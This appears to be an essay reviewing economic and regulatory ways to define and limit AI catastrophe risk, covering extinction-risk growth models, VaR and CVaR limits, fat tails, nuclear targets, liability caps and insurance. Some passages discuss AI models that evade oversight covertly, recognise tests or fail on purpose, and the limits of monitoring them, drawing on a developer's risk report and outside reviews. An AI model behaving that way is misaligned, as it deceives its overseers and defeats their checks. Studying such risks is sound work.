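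| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.9 percent |

When *γ* = 2, even infinite consumption adds little, because utility cannot rise above 7 and is already 6 today. When *γ* is 1 or below, utility has no such limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually assume *γ* is above 1.

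The limit does not apply to longer lives, because they add years of utility rather than utility per year. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the formula for *γ* = 2 would still give a cutoff of about 26 percent. Nearly all of the 29 percent in the table therefore comes from longer lifespans.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff, the highest extinction risk worth accepting. Jones lowers the discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent in the case of infinite consumption with *γ* = 2. If mortality stays the same, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent because extinction now destroys more value. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. Part of that rise occurs because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But in a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year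 and no discounting, doubling the length of life still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

These results treat a death from cancer and a death in a global catastrophe as the same loss. Whether an AI improves safety then depends heavily on what counts as a disaster. At 1 percent annual mortality, a person has a 37 percent chance of living another hundred years, compared with 61 percent at 0.5 percent mortality. An AI that halves mortality therefore improves that person's chance of survival unless its extinction risk is above 39 percent. If safety means the survival of humanity instead, any added extinction risk makes the AI less safe.

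### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the money could remove the whole risk.

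Spending may achieve much less than that, so Jones multiplies three numbers:

1. Effectiveness: each 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level, which gives 0.01.
2. The risk itself: 1 percent.
3. The value of life: $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180.

The ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. A ratio this small is almost the same as safety spending's share of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

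The full model lets effectiveness vary with spending. In the baseline, money can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and Jones explains that spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75 percent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending is far above 1.8 percent because effectiveness at that level of spending is about 0.28 instead of 0.01. Halving the initial risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3 percent of GDP, and caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them.

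The baseline answer, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. At current income, this costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of ten years of spending as if it were the cost of one. If we count all ten years and keep the other assumptions, the best baseline spending is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is somewhat above 2 percent.

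Many AI researchers think the risk is higher than Jones's baseline. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 5 percent risk, the corrected model supports spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. The corrected model can therefore still support large spending on safety, but only if it assumes a higher risk than the baseline, more effective spending or some concern for future generations.

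### Where to draw the line

Suppose one project has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, and another has a 2 percent chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. If both events count as disasters, the projects have a 99 and 98 percent chance of avoiding disaster, so the first counts as safer. Yet in a world of 8 billion people, its expected death toll is 80 million, compared with 20 for the second. If only events that kill at least a million people count as disasters, the second project counts as perfectly safe and the ranking reverses.

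Race models can hide this problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that Armstrong and colleagues' model also covers damage to critical infrastructure from which society eventually recovers, as long as the developers end up with nothing. The model may predict developers' choices well whether or not society recovers, but its disaster probability does not measure how much the public stands to lose.

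If only extinction counts as a disaster, a policy that has a 0.9 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise kills a billion people ranks as safer than one with a 1 percent chance of extinction and no other harm. Maxipok ranks the two policies the same way unless the billion deaths would also damage humanity's long-run prospects.

Even extinction is hard to define for this purpose. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so only premature extinction can count. Extinction would also not necessarily be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced us and lived good lives. But a definition limited to extinction leaves out a permanent global dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

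To include such cases, Greaves considers defining a catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The ranking of policies can then depend on how large the fraction has to be. For example, one policy might carry a 3 percent risk of extinction, and another a 5 percent risk of a permanent regime that would destroy 40 percent of the future's value. The second policy counts as perfectly safe if the threshold is half, but as the more dangerous of the two if the threshold is a third, even though its expected loss is only 2 percent of the future's value, against 3 percent for the first. Greaves also notes that people living under such a regime could not be sure it was permanent, so they might not know whether a catastrophe had happened.

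Jones acknowledges a related limit of the growth models, which treat the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says this view could lead to lower cutoffs. Comparing the death of 1 percent of the population with a 1 percent chance of extinction gives a different ranking under each of three definitions of disaster.

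| What counts as a disaster | Success probability if 1 percent of people are certain to die | Success probability with a 1 percent chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Any event that kills at least a thousand people | 0 | 99 percent |
| Human extinction | 100 percent | 99 percent |
| The death of a particular person, chosen at random | 99 percent | 99 percent |

A modeller can avoid relying on a single threshold for disaster by reporting the chance of reaching each of several death tolls, such as a thousand, a million and the whole population. If one project has the lower chance at every level, it is safer whichever level counts as a disaster. Neither of the two projects at the start of this discussion is safer at every level, because the one that risks extinction is less likely to kill at least a thousand people but more likely to kill at least a million.

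## Safety as a limit on tail risk

A regulator can also set a maximum probability for losses above a given size. Such a rule is a chance constraint. If *L* is the loss, with a negative *L* standing for a gain, the rule is

P(*L* > *ℓ*) ≤ *α*,

where the regulator chooses both the loss *ℓ* and the probability *α*. Value at risk (VaR) fixes the probability and gives the smallest loss that satisfies the rule:

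VaR(*α*) = min{*ℓ* : P(*L* > *ℓ*) ≤ *α*}.

A project therefore meets the chance constraint exactly when its VaR is no higher than *ℓ*, so the two are the same rule written in different ways. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also depends on how bad the losses beyond that point are, because it averages VaR over every probability from zero to *α*:

CVaR(*α*) = (1/*α*) ∫₀^*α* VaR(*u*) d*u*.

In Jensen's two-outcome example, a project either gains *p* or loses *p*. If the chance of failure, *f*, is below 1 percent, the worst 1 percent of cases contains all the failures and some successes, so CVaR at the 1 percent level is *p*(200*f* − 1).

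| Chance of failure | VaR at 1 percent | CVaR at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | loss of *p* | loss of *p* |
| 1.1 percent | loss of *p* | loss of *p* |
| 0.9 percent | gain of *p* | loss of 0.8*p* |
| 0.5 percent | gain of *p* | 0 |
| 0 | gain of *p* | gain of *p* |

If a developer cuts its chance of failure from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, neither VaR nor CVaR changes. If it then cuts the chance to 0.9 percent, VaR goes from a loss of *p* to a gain of *p*, while CVaR falls only from a loss of *p* to a loss of 0.8*p*. After that, a developer judged by VaR has no further reason to make failure rarer. A regulator using VaR would therefore have to know whether the true chance of failure is above or below 1 percent, and nobody can currently estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely.

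CVaR also has a weakness in this example. Gains offset losses, so a limit on CVaR doesn't restrain performance when the failure chance is 0.5 percent or lower. A regulator can fix this by counting only harm. CVaR is then 100*fp* for failure chances up to 1 percent, and a limit of *ℓ* always caps performance. With a failure chance of 0.1 percent, the cap is 10*ℓ*.

### Adding risks together

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all of them:

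1. Monotonicity: if one project does at least as badly as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
2. Translation invariance: adding a certain gain of *k* lowers the risk by *k*.
3. Homogeneity: doubling every gain and loss doubles the risk.
4. Subadditivity: the risk of two projects together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure. VaR has every property of one except subadditivity, which a regulator supervising many developers needs. Suppose two independent systems each have a 0.9 percent chance of failing. At the 1 percent level, each has a VaR equal to a gain of *p*, which suggests that the pair should show a gain of 2*p*. But the chance that at least one fails is about 1.8 percent, so their combined VaR is zero. Each system would therefore pass a test that requires a gain, but the two together would not. With a hundred such systems,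 each would pass even though the chance of at least one failure would be about 60 percent.

If a regulator limits each developer's CVaR, the developers' combined CVaR cannot exceed the sum of those limits. For example, ten developers that are each allowed a CVaR of 1 cannot have a combined CVaR above 10, whether or not their failures are related.

VaR can also rise after a mean-preserving contraction, although no risk-averse person would object to one. For example, suppose a project with a 0.9 percent chance of losing 10 is redesigned to have a 1.8 percent chance of losing 5. The average loss stays at 0.09, but VaR at the 1 percent level rises from 0 to 5, while CVaR falls from 9 to 5. CVaR never rises after a mean-preserving contraction, because it depends on average shortfalls below a target, and a contraction cannot increase the average shortfall for any target.

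*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, defends VaR with theory and simulations which indicate that it is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to switch to a more complicated measure. This defence is fair for a bank whose losses come in every size, but weaker for an AI system that either works or causes a disaster, because the subadditivity violations described above occur when a large loss has a probability close to the regulator's cut-off.

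Assuming that AI agents fail independently is optimistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 percent of AI agent deployments depend on three providers of underlying models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this dependence with CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall. It proves that when a group of agents shares a flawed model, the group's tail risk cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents are added.

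Suppose each system does one unit of harm when it fails. If systems fail independently, each with a probability of 0.9 percent, the average harm per system in the worst 1 percent of cases shrinks towards 0.009 as the number of systems grows. But if a shared flaw has a 0.5 percent chance of making them all fail together, that average is at least 0.5, however many systems there are.

Translation invariance also fits AI less well than banking. A bank with risky loans can hold extra capital, and each extra dollar covers a dollar of losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing equivalent to capital exists for harm from AI agents, and that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that human review cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. The conclusion does not follow where a reviewer can hold an action back until someone approves it.

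### When a VaR limit makes the worst losses larger

In finance, Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) studies an investor who maximises expected utility but must keep wealth above a floor with a stated probability. It finds that this investor can lose more in the worst states of the economy than an investor with no limit.

This happens because protection costs most in the worst states, and the rule lets the investor leave a few states unprotected. In the example below, an investor with 100 units of wealth buys claims on three states of the economy. Each claim pays 1 unit if its state occurs. The investor's utility is the logarithm of wealth, and the limit allows at most a 1 percent chance of losing more than 10 units.

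| State | Probability | Price of a claim | Final wealth without the limit | Final wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 percent | 0.69 | 130 | 109 |
| Bad | 9 percent | 0.27 | 33 | 90 |
| Terrible | 1 percent | 0.04 | 25 | 21 |

To satisfy the limit, the investor buys enough protection to finish with 90 in the bad state. The investor pays for it by accepting less in the other two states, so the loss in the terrible state rises from 75 to 79. Basak and Shapiro suggested limiting the expected size of the loss instead, which gives the investor a reason to protect the worst states too.

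The result for this investor carries over to an AI developer only under several conditions. The developer must be able to choose separately how much harm occurs in each kind of disaster. The worst disasters must be the most expensive to guard against, relative to their probability. Money spent on preventing moderate accidents must leave less for preventing extreme ones. The limit must also bind, and the regulator must check only how often losses exceed *ℓ*.

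A developer with a fixed safety budget might spend it on the failures that count towards the limit and neglect the rarer ones. But a good deal of safety work, such as better security or a reliable way to shut a system down, makes both small and large accidents less likely. In Basak and Shapiro's model, by contrast, investors can buy claims on separate states of the economy, so they can reduce their losses in some states without reducing them in others. Their result is therefore a warning about how regulators write limits, not a prediction about AI developers.

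Jensen's example produces a similar outcome more simply. Ignoring costs, a developer with the utility function −e^(−*x*) and a 90 percent chance of success chooses a performance of about 1.1. If the regulator then requires a VaR of no more than 0.5 at the 1 percent level, the developer can either cut performance to 0.5 or raise the chance of success to 99 percent, where the rule permits any performance. At 99 percent, it prefers a performance of about 2.3. Disaster is then a tenth as likely but about twice as large, so the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases rises from 1.1 to 2.3. A CVaR limit of 0.5 would rule out this choice.

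### Fat tails

CVaR depends on the size of losses that may never have happened, so an estimate of it is only as accurate as the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose the chance that an accident kills more than *x* people is *x*^(−*k*). A lower *k* means a fatter tail, which makes very large disasters more common relative to moderate ones.

| *k* | VaR at 1 percent (deaths) | CVaR at 1 percent with no maximum death toll | CVaR at 1 percent if deaths cannot exceed 8 billion |
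|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite | 1,920 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | infinite | 17.9 million |

When *k* is 1 or less, the average has no finite value unless something limits the size of the disaster. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) made a related argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem, and it runs as follows:

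1. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less of it. In a standard model, its value is *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is consumption and *η* measures risk aversion.
2. If *y* is the logarithm of consumption, that value equals e^(−*ηy*), which grows exponentially as *y* falls.
3. If *y* follows a bell curve with a known variance, very low values are so improbable that the average of e^(−*ηy*) is finite.
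4. Nobody knows the variance, however, and has to estimate it from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty replaces the bell curve with a fatter-tailed distribution, whose probabilities fall only as a power of *y*.
5. Exponential growth outpaces any power, so the average is infinite. Society should then be willing to pay without limit for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

More data makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make the answer finite, because any finite sample leaves some uncertainty about the variance. Weitzman did not take the infinite answer literally. Limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, for example by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, makes the answer finite. But the amount society should pay then depends heavily on that limit, and nobody knows what the limit should be.

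William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if people are strongly risk-averse as consumption approaches zero, the tail is very fat, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. The last condition seems unlikely to hold for climate change, which unfolds over decades, but it is harder to dismiss for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become powerful enough to overcome a state or all of humanity.

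Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), objected to the idea that an extra unit of consumption could be infinitely valuable. If its value has a ceiling, the average value is finite however fat the tail, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Suppose *η* = 2, and compare a 0.1 percent chance that consumption falls to a hundredth of its present level with a 2 percent chance that it falls to a tenth. Without a ceiling, the rarer disaster adds 10 to the average and the more common one adds 2. With a ceiling of 100, they add 0.1 and 2. Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and society cannot spend nearly all its income on each.

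Horowitz and Lange (2014) point out in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that an infinite value for the first guaranteed unit does not mean society should keep transferring more. Once people in the future are sure of having one unit, their consumption cannot fall to zero, so a second unit has finite value.

These replies refute the claim that society should spend any amount to reduce a fat-tailed risk, but not Weitzman's more modest claim that the answer can depend mainly on assumptions about the worst outcomes. Jones's models of existential risk avoid infinities because they count extinction as zero utility, which is a finite loss. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a large part of the reason Jones's cutoffs stay well above zero.

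There is little evidence about which row of the table describes AI. Trout and colleagues see signs that the tails are getting fatter, since the worst incidents have gone from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But AI use grew enormously over the same period, and more use would make the worst incident more severe even if the shape of the tail stayed the same.

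### Numerical targets

Nuclear regulators have used explicit risk targets for decades. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident or to their risk of dying from cancer. The Commission also uses working targets of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 reactor-years.

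Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a target in the form of a chance constraint. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000, with an objective of 1 in 10 million. The same limit applies whether the accident kills 100 people or 100,000. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites avoid this by lowering the permitted probability as the death toll rises, from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths to 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more. The limit falls with the square of the death toll, as in the *k* = 2 row of the table above.

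Aviation regulators set limits for each way an aircraft's systems can fail. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided this rate among them, which gives one in a billion each. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

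Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including finance, cybersecurity and submarines, and found that each combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events it considers unacceptable. They recommend the same combination for AI, but note that developers cannot yet offer such guarantees because training produces systems whose internal workings nobody specified.

Each of these targets applies to a single reactor, site or flight hour, so the total risk grows with the industry. If each of 400 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 4 percent a year. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether a limit covers one model, one developer or the whole industry, and over what period.

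Applying the nuclear figures to AI would produce a very strict policy. When the US commission set its goals, an American's risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1 percent of that is 1 in 2 million. Extinction would kill everyone, so the same standard would limit extinction risk from AI to 1 in 2 million a year. Jones's illustrative figure of 1 percent a year is 20,000 times higher, yet Jones's planner sometimes accepts it in return for faster growth. Jones's cutoff depends almost entirely on how much AI benefits people, whereas the nuclear goal is set without regard to a plant's public benefits.

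*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes limits on how much an AI system may raise the probability of a given amount of harm. It describes such limits as more principled than capability thresholds, which trigger extra precautions when an AI can perform certain dangerous tasks. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, however, it advises companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds only to help choose them. This is sensible as a stopgap, but as Touzet and colleagues stress, capability is a source of risk and not a measure of it. A capability threshold therefore limits tail risk only if someone has correctly worked out how capability leads to risk.

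### Evidence that a limit holds

The most direct evidence for a low failure rate is a long record without failures. If each independent trial has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of 299 clean trials in a row is just under 5 percent, so 299 clean trials rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above *q* with the same confidence requires about 3/*q* clean trials. That is 30,000 reactor-years for the reactor target of 1 in 10,000, and three billion flight hours for the aviation target. The world's civil nuclear plants have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, and that record includes the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

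Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in a thousand times, both will fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this reasoning doesn't work for software. Software fails because of design errors, and separately written programs can contain the same errors. The same objection applies to safeguards that rely on similar AI models to monitor one another.

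Analysts can also list the ways a disaster might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that for advanced AI, nobody can name all the events that need a probability. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. An estimate based on past events alone leaves out the last two groups. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Such work can identify disasters that nobody had imagined, but it cannot establish how many remain unimagined, and a bound on total risk requires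 knowing that.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that a disaster caused by misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely. One is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. A regulator could not compare these verbal ratings with a numerical limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year.

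Several of the claims depend on the models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight on purpose. If they lack these capabilities, the absence of serious misconduct in the company's records is good evidence that little has occurred; otherwise, several of the arguments weaken at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

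*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) shows how much a shared assumption like this can matter. Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so making the original estimate more precise would hardly help.

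Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's case in October for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

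Doubt about whether an assessment would detect a high risk matters most for a limit on tail risk. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. A reassuring report would appear 90 percent of the time if the risk were low, but also 60 percent of the time if it were high. The report should lower the assessor's estimate only to about 7 percent. A regulator who wants to confirm a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that would almost never appear if the limit did not hold.

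Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

Limited capability is better evidence of safety than a clean record, because a model that repeatedly fails at the steps a disaster would require probably cannot cause one, unless it is failing on purpose. But this evidence applies only until a more capable model arrives. METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI will automate AI research, show how quickly such evidence can become outdated. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July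 was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works with METR, thinks that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. It is hard to tell, for instance, whether a model does well on an alignment test because it is safe or because it learned to pass during training. Outside scientists could investigate this if they had the test results and the details of how the company trained the model.

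## Safety as a cap on the size of harm

A regulator who cannot confirm that a disaster is unlikely can try to limit how large it could be. Under this definition, a project is safe when its loss *L* cannot exceed some amount *ℓ*. This is the chance constraint P(*L* > *ℓ*) ≤ *α* with *α* = 0. The regulator still has to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is.

### Three kinds of cap

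The word "cap" can refer to three different rules:

- A cap on harm limits the damage that can physically occur, for example by giving an AI agent an account with only $10,000 in it.
- A cap on performance limits how capable the AI is or how widely the developer deploys it.
- A cap on liability limits what the developer must pay after a disaster and leaves the disaster itself as large as before.

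Jensen's two-outcome example, in which a project either gains or loses *p*, shows how much the effects of capping harm, performance and liability differ. Suppose the odds of success, *s*, are 0.5, so the chance of success is one in three, and the developer can choose any performance *p* up to 10. The developer is risk-neutral (it cares only about its average payoff). With no cap, it expects to lose *p*/3, so it chooses *p* = 0. The table compares this case with a cap of 1 on harm, performance or liability.

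| Rule | Performance the developer chooses | Developer's expected payoff | Full expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm cannot exceed 1 | 10 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Performance cannot exceed 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer pays no more than 1 | 10 | 2.67 | −3.33 |

The developer faces the same payoffs under a harm cap as under a liability cap, so it makes the same choice. The public is much worse off under the liability cap, because it bears 9 of the 10 units of loss whenever the project fails, which happens two times in three.

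The performance cap changes nothing here because the developer already prefers to stay out. With better odds, at *s* = 9, the developer would choose *p* = 10 and expect to gain 8, and a performance cap of 1 would reduce that gain to 0.8. A harm cap keeps the gains and removes most of the losses, so it is the best of the three wherever someone can build one.

Harm is easiest to cap when it accumulates through many separate actions. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that puts a price on the risk of each action an AI agent proposes and carries out only those that fit within a fixed reserve. The system still refers commitments to outside parties, such as a legal email, to a human, because the operator cannot reverse them alone. A similar budget is hard to imagine for an AI that helps someone design a pathogen, since a single answer could lead to almost any number of deaths.

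### Choosing the best worst case

A decision-maker who cares only about the largest possible loss follows the maximin rule and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Jensen's example, the worst outcome is a loss of *p* unless success is certain. The maximin choice is therefore *p* = 0 even when the chance of success is 99.9999 percent, and safety work that makes failure rarer without ruling it out has no value under this rule.

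The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends the rule for some catastrophes. The setting is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein starts from three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
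2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, the extra $50 seems a poor reason to risk being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify any precaution.

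One complaint is that these conditions make the rule trivial, since people should obviously give up gains that hardly matter to avoid a catastrophe. Sunstein replies that real disputes seldom look like this, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. AI therefore seems to fail the second condition, that the gains hardly matter. Jones's growth model supports a more exact version of this point. With *γ* = 2, the condition nearly holds for wealth but fails for medicine, because longer lives justify a much larger risk of extinction than extra consumption does.

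Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Most people would accept a one in a million chance of a terrible outcome in return for a near-certainty of a very good one. Sunstein answers that this example assumes known probabilities, which Knightian uncertainty rules out. Milton Friedman denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. But a probability inferred from someone's choices may have no good basis, and Sunstein notes that one could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of two pet Labradors.

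The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 5 percent, and that is often enough to act on. A softer rule than maximin then assumes the worst probability in the range instead of the worst outcome. If the chance of success in Jensen's example is between 60 and 90 percent, the project gains at least 0.2*p* on average, and a risk-neutral public should go ahead. If the range is 40 to 90 percent, the project could lose 0.2*p* on average, so *p* should be zero under the softer rule, as it is under maximin. Safety research has value again under the softer rule because it can raise the bottom of the range.

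For the cases that remain, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much the public would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, although a country can easily absorb a loss of $10 million. Sunstein's earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but he finds it attractive under certain conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. That condition is sensible, but a regulator who can judge a disaster "not improbable" already has some idea of its probability.

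Maximin also gives no way to choose between policies that could each lead to human extinction. Advanced AI might cause extinction, but so might an engineered pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If both are possible, allowing AI and banning it have the same worst case, so the regulator has to compare probabilities.

### The judgment-proof problem

In the liability example, the cap turns a project that nobody should start into one that the developer wants to run at full scale. With *p* = 10 and a liability cap of 1, the developer goes ahead whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, even though the project is worth doing only if the chance is above 50 percent. The result depends on the developer's attitude to risk. A developer with the utility function −e^(−*x*) would stay out when *s* = 0.5 despite the cap, because no gain could make up for a two in three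 chance of losing 1.

A developer can face a liability cap even if no law sets one, because it cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and so treats the liability as $30,000. People with few assets therefore take part in dangerous activities too often and with too little care. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

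The second effect can be large. Suppose a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, its probability is 1/(1+*s*), and each unit of safety effort *s* costs 1. A risk-neutral developer liable for all the harm minimises *s* + 10,000/(1+*s*) by choosing *s* = 99, which makes the probability of disaster 1 percent. If it can pay only 100, a hundredth of the harm, it chooses *s* = 9, and the probability is ten times higher, at 10 percent. The disaster is the same size in both cases, so a measure of severity alone would be the same.

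These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a developer that takes the required care is not liable. If the law required *s* = 99 in the example, the developer would comply once its assets reached 2,500, a quarter of the possible harm. But a court would have to know how much care was enough, and AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure safety, let alone how much is enough.

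There is a reasonable argument for capping liability when a developer receives only a small part of the benefit it creates. Suppose a project has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses 10, and the developer receives a tenth of the gain but bears the whole loss. The developer expects to lose 1.2, so it abandons a project with an expected value of 6 to society. With liability capped at 1, it expects to gain 0.6 and pursues the project. Paying the developer for success could have the same effect without reducing its liability for failure, so the argument for a cap is stronger where the government cannot arrange such a payment.

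### Insurance

Developers who cannot pay for a disaster also have little reason to insure against one. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. A risk-neutral buyer would refuse the policy, and a risk-averse buyer might refuse it too.

The government could make insurance compulsory. Premiums would then reflect the whole expected harm, which would discourage projects that are not worth their risk. If insurers can see how careful each developer is and charge accordingly, developers in Shavell's model take the right amount of care. If insurers cannot see this, a fully insured developer takes no care, which is worse than leaving it uninsured with its own assets at stake. Requiring a minimum level of assets avoids this problem but shuts out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell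 also considers direct safety regulation, but its effectiveness is limited by how well the regulator knows what to require.

Trout and colleagues found that insurers mostly cover AI agents by accident, through older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They think explicit cover with limits in the billions of dollars is possible by 2030. They want insurers to base prices on tests of how AI systems perform, which would make care more visible, as Shavell's model requires. Such pricing should work better for everyday business losses than for loss of control, where METR doubted that even a leading developer's own methods would detect a higher risk.

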